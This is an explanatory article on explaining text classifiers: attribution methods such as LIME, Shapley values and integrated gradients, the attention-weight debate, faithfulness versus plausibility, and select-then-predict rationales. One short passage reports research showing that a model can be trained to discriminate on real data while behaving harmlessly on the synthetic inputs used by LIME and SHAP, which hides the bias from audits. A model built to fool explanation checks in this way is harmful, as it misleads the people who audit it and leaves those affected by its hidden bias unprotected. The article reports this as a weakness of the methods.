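# Explaining Text Classifiers: Attribution, Rationales and the Standards of Expert Domains

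## What counts as an explanation of a text classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a document. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative, flag posts as hate speech, or predict whether a court will find that a state has breached a human rights treaty. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. It uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, then chooses the label with the highest score. Usually it also converts the scores into probabilities. If a review receives 2.1 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", the standard conversion (raise the constant e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum) gives about 0.85 and 0.15, and the output is "positive". Researchers often call the 0.85 the model's confidence, but the calculation does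 not guarantee that predictions with this value are right 85% of the time.

The classifier may be a fairly small language model such as Google's BERT (2018). After the model's general training on text, developers fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. The classifier may also be a large language model like those behind chat assistants, which receives the document with an instruction and a list of labels, and generates a label. This model also computes a probability for every possible next token, but the company that runs it may not disclose these scores. A large language model can also generate a reason along with the label. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses the term "self-explanation" for free text that comes from the same model as the prediction.

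In either case, the classifier computes scores from tokens using a very large number of learned values, and a full printout of the arithmetic would be useless to almost everyone. An explanation therefore has to leave things out. It may describe the model as a whole, but someone whose post a platform has removed will want an explanation of that one decision, which is harder to give and more contested.

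### Four forms of explanation

A classifier labels an invented film review, "Superb acting in a film that drags", as positive. The table gives four explanations of that label, with made-up numbers.

| Form | Explanation of the label "positive" |
|---|---|
| Attribution | superb +1.6, acting +0.3, drags −0.7, other words near 0 |
| Rationale | "Superb acting" |
| Written explanation | "The reviewer's praise for the performances outweighs the complaint about the pace." |
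| Counterfactual edit | Change "Superb" to "Wooden" and the label becomes "negative". |

An attribution gives each word or token a number for how much it contributed to the score of a label. It also shows which words count against the label, and by how much. A rationale is a part of the input that a person or a model selects as the reason for the label. In its simplest form, it either includes a word or leaves it out. One can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the words above some threshold, but this can discard words that mattered. In an example from *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), "okay" has a value of 0.4 and "fine" has a value of 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 discards "okay" even though both words mattered.

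A written explanation gives the reason in new sentences. It can relate one piece of evidence to another and use a profession's vocabulary, which a highlighted phrase cannot do unless the document happens to contain the right words. However, it can also include considerations that played no part in the computation. A counterfactual edit is a change to the text that would change the label. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running it on the edited text, but many different edits may change the same label, and a successful edit does not show how the edited words affected the decision.

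Researchers use the word "rationale" inconsistently. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply it to both selected text and free-text reasons, whereas *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reserves it for a snippet from the source text that supports a category. The narrower sense is more useful because selecting text and composing text can go wrong in different ways. Selected rationales also differ in how much they are meant to cover. Some researchers have told their annotators (the people who label the data) to highlight every word that indicates the label, while others have told them to mark only enough to be convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that comparing an exhaustive rationale with a merely adequate one will understate how much the two agree.

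### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

All four explanations of the film review sound reasonable, but that doesn't show that any of them is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process by which the model reached its output. Other authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" and faithfulness "fidelity" or "trustworthiness".

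Suppose that the training reviews came from two websites, one where most reviewers were favourable and wrote "film", and another where most were unfavourable and wrote "movie". A classifier could then do well in training by relying on that one word. It labels "Superb acting in a film that drags" as positive because of "film". An explanation that highlights "Superb acting" is plausible but unfaithful. An attribution that puts all the weight on "film" is faithful, but readers would find it implausible because the word is no reason to think the review favourable. They would be right, but the fault is in the classifier, which the attribution describes correctly. A developer who replaced the attribution with a more plausible one would lose the warning that the classifier will fail on favourable reviews that say "movie".

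Plausible but unfaithful explanations can arise without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on reasons written by people, writes a reason for each decision. This training makes the output more like what people would say, but doesn't ensure that it reflects the classifier's computation. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

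Two rules for testing follow from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Human ratings cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. A test also should not depend on the correct labels, since wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and the explanation may be something no careful annotator would mark. Jacovi and Goldberg are equally sceptical of evidence that users make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would never reflect how the classifier reached its predictions.

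Researchers commonly measure an explanation's plausibility by its overlap with human rationales. Low overlap may mean that the classifier relies on spurious cues, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, or that the explanation method has misdescribed a sound classifier, and the overlap alone does not show which. Their survey also reports work by Carton and colleagues in which human rationales themselves scored poorly on measures of faithfulness, as one would expect if people and models solve the task differently.

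Faithfulness has no direct measure because researchers have no agreed formal account of a model's "reasoning process" to compare an explanation with. They rely instead on indirect tests. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure how the classifier's confidence changes when it receives only the rationale and when it receives the text without the rationale, respectively. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as a problem that is still open, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that a yes-or-no standard is too strict, because any explanation shorter than the computation loses information and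 a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, so a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only for some kinds of input.

### Why there may be no single right explanation

Unlike the film review, many documents lack a single, fairly obvious justification for their label. The reasons vary, and they affect what an explanation can achieve.

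Ambiguity means that a text, or the information supplied with it, permits more than one reading. For example, "The special effects are unbelievable" may be admiration or mockery. Subjectivity means that competent readers understand a text the same way but judge it differently because their values or standards differ. Two moderators may agree on what a joke about a religion says, but one may label it hate speech and the other acceptable satire. Domain norms are a field's rules about what counts as evidence, which criteria apply and how a conclusion must be justified. A lay reader may justify the label "violation of Article 8" (the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights) by pointing to a police search of a flat, but a lawyer must also show, for instance, that the search had no basis in law or was not necessary in a democratic society.

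More context can resolve an ambiguity. If the next sentence of the review is "I could see the wires", the effects were bad. But context won't settle the disagreement between the two moderators, because they already agree about the meaning. An explanation of either label has to make clear whose standard the label reflects. Domain norms may leave room for disagreement about the outcome, but they fix what any acceptable justification has to address. An explanation that satisfies a layperson can therefore be unacceptable to a professional, even if everything in it is true.

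Research on annotation supports distinguishing ambiguity from subjectivity. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) used 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. They argue that problems that look the same in the finished labels often call for different changes to the annotation process. But the sources are hard to separate in a given dataset. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that they interact, since annotators from different groups may resolve the same ambiguous phrase in systematically different ways. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns of circular reasoning, in which researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that assumption to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate.

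Legitimate disagreement of this sort is called human label variation, to distinguish it from annotation error, such as a careless click or a misread instruction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that over 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Preferences are especially subjective, so such variation may well be less common in tasks like sorting news articles by topic.

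The classifier computed one set of scores for the sentence about special effects, however many readings the sentence allows, and a faithful explanation describes that computation. More readings increase the number of justifications that people have good grounds to accept. Whether an explanation matches the criteria that experts use (its expert alignment) is therefore a separate question from whether it is faithful.

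### How researchers measure agreement

Claims about disagreement need a number, but the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label is misleading because it does not account for chance agreement, as Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). If 95% of items belong to one of two categories, two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree on average on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

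Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance. Then

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

so that kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually achieved. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In a small example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators, A and B, sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

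| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 items, so observed agreement (Ao) is 0.70. A uses "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Here the annotators disagreed on 30% of items, which is about 65% of the 46% expected by chance.

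Krippendorff's alpha is defined as α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Values of 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. Alpha estimates chance from the pooled labels of all annotators, not from each annotator's labels separately, but this makes little difference for the table above, where alpha is about 0.34. Its advantage is that it handles any number of annotators and missing labels, and can count some disagreements as worse than others, so that a clash between "hate speech" and "harmless" weighs more than one between "hate speech" and "offensive". By a common convention in the social sciences, an alpha of at least 0.8 is good enough to rely on, and values from 0.667 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

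A high value of either coefficient doesn't show that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice, and Harvey and colleagues add that annotators can all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A low coefficient is also hard to interpret, because carelessness, ambiguity and annotators' conflicting values all reduce agreement.

Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. Two annotators can both label the film review positive, one because of "Superb" and the other because of "acting", and this difference won't affect kappa for the labels. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe such within-label variation as common, since studies that compare human rationales usually find low agreement, though better than random. In one legal dataset they describe, the annotators fell into groups by how they reasoned, some holistically and others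 from the bare minimum of text.

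## How do attribution methods score words?

A post-hoc attribution method explains a finished classifier without changing it. The method has to calculate a value for each word because the classifier doesn't store these values. Some methods remove words and record how the classifier's score changes. Others measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Different methods can give the same word different values, sometimes with opposite signs.

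A two-word document is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that a classifier gives these scores for the label "positive":

| Text | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not good | 0.1 |

This example uses invented numbers for a classifier that treats "good" as favourable unless "not" comes before it. The task is to explain why the classifier gives "not good" a score of 0.1.

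### Removing words

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change:

attribution of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where f(x) is the score of the full text. For "not" this gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and for "good" it gives 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. It may seem odd that "good" counts against "positive", but the comparison is between "not good" and "not", and "not good" has the lower score. Occlusion is simple and needs only one extra run of the classifier per word. Its weakness is that it tests each word only with all the others in place. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either one may barely change the score because the other remains, and both words then receive values near zero.

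LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) deletes words in many combinations. The program makes copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

Here d is the number of words, and zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The program chooses the values of φ that minimise

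Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + penalty

where π(z) is the weight of a copy and the penalty usually favours explanations that use few words. The fitted φ for each word is its attribution.

With two words there are only four possible copies, so one can work out the result by hand. Without the penalty, and with weights of 1 for the full text, 0.2 for each one-word text and 0.1 for the empty text, the best fit gives "not" −0.6 and "good" −0.1. If all four copies have the same weight, the values are −0.45 and +0.05, so changing the weights reverses the sign of "good". The fit is poor in both cases because no linear model can reproduce these four scores. With the first set of weights, the linear model predicts 0.83 for the empty text, whose real score is 0.5.

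Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and credits each word with the change it makes in the classifier's output. Since that change depends on which words are already there, the method averages it over every possible order.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
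|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. Here v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

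The values −0.45 and +0.05 add up to −0.4, the difference between the full text's score and the empty text's score (0.1 − 0.5). This property is called completeness. The occlusion values add up to −1.1, so they can't be shares of that difference. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties: it is complete, it treats interchangeable members equally, it gives nothing to a member who never makes a difference, and its results for two games add up to its result for the combined game.

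Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because a text of just 20 words has more than a million subsets. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 words. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for calculating or approximating Shapley values for a model's inputs. Its best-known general version, KernelSHAP, is a LIME-style regression with a particular choice of weights and no penalty. It must match the scores of the full and empty texts exactly, and it gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words. Using every subset would recover the Shapley values exactly, but in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample, so two runs can give somewhat different answers.

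### Using gradients

A neural classifier represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one of these numbers changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for all of them. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for the token:

attribution of token i = Σₖ eᵢₖ × ∂f/∂eᵢₖ

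where eᵢₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token i.

To apply this to "not good", one has to say what the score is when a word is only partly present. Let a be the amount of "not" and b the amount of "good", each running from 0 to 1. The simplest formula that reproduces the four scores is

f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab

At the full text, where a and b are both 1, the gradient is −0.1 − 0.7 = −0.8 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 for "good". Multiplying each gradient by its input value of 1 doesn't change it, and the resulting scores are the same as for occlusion.

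Gradients can understate a feature's contribution when the score has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises by 0.993, but almost all the rise comes early, and the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Gradient times input therefore assigns a contribution of 0.034 to the feature that produced the entire score. A classifier that is already certain after reading "superb" may behave the same way.

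Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. It requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of zeros in place of every embedding. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

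Here xᵢ is a single number in the input, and a token's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. In practice, the program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The attributions are complete because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise from one end to the other. In the saturation example, this gives the correct answer, 0.993.

For "not good" with the empty text as the baseline, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "good" falls steadily from +0.4 to −0.3, averaging +0.05, and the gradient for "not" falls from −0.1 to −0.8, averaging −0.45. These averages match the Shapley values because the formula above is simple. In a deep network, the two methods usually give different results.

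The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the text "good" instead of the empty text, only *a* changes along the path, so "not" receives −0.8 and "good" receives 0. Both attributions are correct, but the first explains why "not good" scores lower than the empty text, and the second explains why it scores lower than "good".

### Why the methods disagree about "good"

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
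|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| Gradient times input | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.10 |
| LIME (weights 1, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Shapley values | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Integrated gradients (empty baseline) | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

The disagreement comes from the term −0.7ab in the formula, which neither word produces alone and which a list with one number per word can't show separately. Occlusion assigns the whole −0.7 to each word, so the sum of its values counts the term twice. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each, so "good" receives 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05. The negative value is right for someone who wants to know what deleting "good" from this text would do, while the positive value is right for someone who wants to divide the total change among the words and accepts an equal split of their joint effect. A user who sees only a coloured heatmap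 can't tell which of the two it shows.

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and how to pass credit backwards through a network's layers. The last choice applies to methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distribute the score layer by layer under fixed rules. They argue that every method makes such assumptions, and propose a checklist for reporting them.

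In practice the disagreement is large. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Sarpong and Commey reply that methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. They want researchers, before reporting a disagreement, to check that both methods explain the same score, divide the text into the same units and use the same baseline, and to measure the sampling error.

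This is sensible advice, but Sarpong and Commey go too far when they say that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". If a classifier's score were a sum of separate contributions from each word, every method in the table would give the same values, provided they all treated absence the same way and LIME used no penalty. A gap between occlusion and Shapley values therefore shows that the effect of some words in the classifier depends on others, as it does with "not" and "good".

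### Choices peculiar to text

Methods that score a word by removing it must decide what to put in its place, and text has no equivalent of the average blood pressure that can fill a gap in a table of patient data. A program can delete the word, replace it with a special mask token, set its embedding to zeros, or use likely substitutes from a language model. The first three often produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, few reviews consist only of the word "not", so training gave the classifier little reason to score it sensibly, yet the occlusion and Shapley values for "good" both depend on its score of 0.4. Substitutes from a language model look more natural but introduce new meanings. If the model fills "not ___" with "bad", then "not good" is compared with "not bad", and "good" appears to lower the score more than it does when the comparison is with "not" alone.

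Developers can also use unnatural inputs to hide a model's discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can train a model that discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The explanations make the model look fair because they describe its behaviour on inputs that will never occur in use.

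A long word may consist of several tokens, whose scores must be combined to score the word. Suppose "unbelievable" splits into three tokens with attributions of −0.6, +0.1 and +0.1. Adding them gives −0.4, averaging gives about −0.13, and keeping the one with the largest absolute value gives −0.6. Adding preserves completeness, while averaging makes long words look less important than short ones.

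Negation is one case of a general difficulty with phrases. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for comparing attribution methods, includes a heatmap for "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", a sentence its classifier got wrong. No single word makes the sentence an insult. Some methods score combinations of words, including a version of SHAP in the package. For "not good", such a method could report +0.4 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and −0.7 for the pair, which describes the classifier better than any two single-word scores could. But a document of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and idioms and sarcasm often involve more than two words.

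A word's attribution also depends on which score is explained. The previous section's film review received 2.1 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 0.85. If deleting a word leaves the "positive" score at 2.1 but raises the "negative" score to 1.4, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.67. The word's occlusion value is then 0 for the raw "positive" score and about 0.18 for the probability.

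The choice of which label to explain matters just as much. In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They explained the score of the correct label, so words with positive values pushed the model towards the right answer and words with negative values pushed it away. They reported results for examples that the models got wrong, so the explained label was one that the model had not chosen. This is useful for finding out what misled a classifier, but someone who wants to know why a platform removed a post needs an explanation of the label that the classifier chose.

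When a language model generates its label as text, it has no single built-in score for "hate speech". A researcher might explain the probability of the label's first token, the probability of all its tokens together, or the difference between the values for two competing labels. The instruction is also part of the input, so rewording it can change the attributions. If the model writes out reasoning before the label, the label depends partly on that reasoning, which an attribution method has to either treat as input or trace back to the document. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem. They also point to the amount of computation needed to calculate gradients for very large models, and to random sampling, which can produce different outputs for the same input.

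### The dispute over attention weights

Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's large language models, already compute weights that seem usable as word scores. In each layer, the network updates its representation of a token by taking a weighted average of information from the tokens around it. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to 1. Many researchers have displayed them as heatmaps, assuming that a word with a large weight is important to the prediction.

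Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the objection, different attention weights can produce the same or almost the same prediction, so the prediction does not determine a unique set of weights. This could happen if, by the later layers, the representations of several tokens all carry the information that the review contains "superb". Moving weight from one of these tokens to another would then change the heatmap but leave the weighted average almost the same.

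Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They treat attention as one plausible explanation among several. They consider an alternative set of weights weak evidence against attention unless the model could plausibly have produced it, so they proposed testing for that. The main disagreement is over whether an explanation has to be unique. The network used the weights shown in the heatmap, so they describe a step in the computation. But readers usually infer from the heatmap that the prediction depended on the highlighted words more than on the others, and this does not follow if very different weights would have given the same result.

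The two sides never resolved their disagreement. Prasad and colleagues chose integrated gradients over attention because of the first paper, but noted the second as a counterpoint. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attention is at best a partial attribution, since it shows which tokens the model attends to but not why that matters for the prediction. Raw attention weights also can't show that "not" counts against the label "positive", because they are never negative and don't refer to any label.

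Later methods use attention as one part of the calculation. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for information the layer passes on unchanged, and then multiplies the matrices together. This tracks information across layers, but the scores are still unsigned and not tied to a particular label. Transformer relevance propagation is an attribution method in the full sense, because it starts with the score of a chosen label and distributes it backwards through the whole network, including the attention layers.

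### Comparisons on real classifiers

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made an early broad comparison of attribution methods in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They used three datasets with human rationales (film reviews, tweets labelled by sentiment, and pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other) and three kinds of network, including BERT. For each combination of dataset and network, they measured five properties: agreement with human rationales, faithfulness, how well the attributions predicted the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. The consistency measures tested whether explanations were similar when two models processed the same text similarly, and when one model processed two texts similarly. The table gives some of the averages for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

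| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and LIME came first in two. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient-based methods perform best overall. Methods that remove words did better at predicting the model's confidence, as expected, because they work by recording changes in it.

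The last two rows of the table complicate the conclusion. They show the same method with two ways of reducing each token's hundreds of numbers to one. Taking the mean lets positive and negative numbers cancel, but taking the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, does not. If a token had just two values, +3 and −4, the mean would be −0.5 and the L2 norm 5. This choice made more difference than the choice between many of the methods. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. However, the L2 norm is never negative, so the version of gradient times input that did so well can't distinguish words that support the label from words that count against it.

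The averages also mix faithfulness with plausibility, since agreement with human rationales is one of the five properties. On film reviews, random scores reached 0.52 and beat occlusion, so small differences on that dataset are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The comparison left out integrated gradients and attention, and its occlusion replaced words with zeros, so the occlusion results may not hold for other replacements. The findings apply mainly to the particular versions of the methods tested and to the networks of the time.

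Dhaini and colleagues more recently compared eight methods on film reviews, using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, which they had fine-tuned for sentiment. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall. Integrated gradients produced the simplest explanations, meaning they concentrated on few words, and SHAP agreed best with human rationales. A comparison on one model and one dataset can't establish a general ranking, and different tests of faithfulness can rank the same methods differently. But the result shows that a developer who picks the method whose heatmaps look most sensible may not be picking the most faithful one.

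### The impossibility results

One response to this disagreement is to choose a method for its mathematical guarantees. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, shows that users can learn little from two of these guarantees. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

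Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing when used to decide between two hypotheses about the model. For example, a user might want to know whether a small increase in some feature would raise or lower the score. In the worst case, the user's rate of correctly detecting the behaviour and rate of correctly ruling it out add up to no more than 1, which tossing a coin would also achieve.

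Two models with a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway along and then falls to 1. Any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases, because the score is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline and the model has no other feature. Yet a further increase near the input raises the first model's score and, if its downward trend continues, lowers the second's. The attribution accurately measures the difference from the baseline, but it doesn't measure the slope at the input, which is what the user wanted to know.

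Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods will inevitably disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a narrower claim. Their theorems concern whether a user can infer the model's behaviour from a complete and linear method, and do not cover occlusion, which isn't complete.

The theorems don't rule out every use of attributions. Attributions do reveal the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is informative about very small changes to the input. The theorems describe the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable for classifiers in actual use. Knowledge of the data or of how developers trained the model might rule out the cases on which the proof relies. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used images and tabular data, so they don't show how often the failure occurs with text.

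A user can also check whether changing "good" to "great" would alter the label by running the classifier on the new sentence. The result doesn't depend on a baseline or a path, but each run tests only one change, and the user has to know which change to try.

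## How do models select or write their own reasons?

Attribution methods leave the classifier unchanged, and readers have to infer from the scores what the prediction depended on. Developers can instead make the reason part of the output, either by building a model that first selects some of the words and then classifies from those alone, or by asking a language model to write its reasons along with the label. With either approach, the output may read like a reason without explaining the label.

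### Selecting the words first

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the classifier into two networks, a design called select-then-predict. The selector (the paper's "generator") reads the whole text and marks each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The predictor (the paper's "encoder") receives only the kept words and produces the label or rating, so a user can be certain that the predictor did not use the dropped words.

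The training data contains only texts and correct ratings, with no human rationales. The two networks learn together by minimising a cost:

cost = (prediction − correct rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

The first term of the cost rewards accuracy. The rest adds a penalty of λ₁ for each kept word and λ₂ for each switch, which is a place where a kept word stands next to a dropped one. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂. These penalties are for the reader's benefit, since without them the selector could keep the entire text or scattered words. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.01 and the text is "Superb acting in a film that drags". Keeping "Superb acting" means two words and one switch, for a penalty of 0.03. Keeping "Superb" and "film" means two words and three switches, for a penalty of 0.05.

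Lei and colleagues tested the design on about 1.5 million beer reviews, with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences about appearance. A comparison model that used attention weights reached 80.6%. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The selector had therefore learned from ratings alone to find the relevant part of a review. But any word in the right sentence counted as a success, so the test didn't show whether a person would give the same words as the reason.

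### Why selection is hard to train

Developers normally train a neural network by calculating how the loss would change if each learned value changed slightly. This doesn't work for a choice between 0 and 1, because a slight change in the selector usually leaves the same words selected and the loss unchanged. When a change does make a word drop out, the loss jumps. Trying every possible selection is feasible only for the shortest texts.

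Lei and colleagues instead made the selector produce probabilities, from which the program draws a few sample selections. They used the identity

∂E[cost]/∂θ = E[cost × ∂ log p(z)/∂θ]

where z is a selection, p(z) is its probability, θ stands for the selector's learned values, and E is the average over possible selections. The left side is what training needs, and the program can estimate the right side from samples. In effect, training makes costly selections less likely than cheap ones. The estimate is noisy because a selection succeeds or fails as a whole. If keeping "Superb" and "a" gives a good prediction, both words receive the same credit, and many more samples are needed before it becomes clear that "a" contributed nothing.

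Later models often use a smooth approximation instead. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the typical version, Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and, during training, approximates the choice of 0 or 1 with a function that has a usable gradient.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that joint training was unreliable with both sampling and a smooth approximation. The models they tested tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose a fixed length. Results also depended on luck. In five runs that differed only in their random starting point, one version of Lei and colleagues' model scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.84 on sentences from film reviews. (The measure is macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for each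 label and has a maximum of 1.)

Their alternative, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts, and use attention weights or gradients to score each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on these rationales alone.

No step requires a gradient through a yes-or-no choice. The table compares the best version of each method, and all the models are based on BERT or a closely related model.

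| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost little accuracy on whole reviews but a lot on single sentences, where 20% of the text may be only three or four words.

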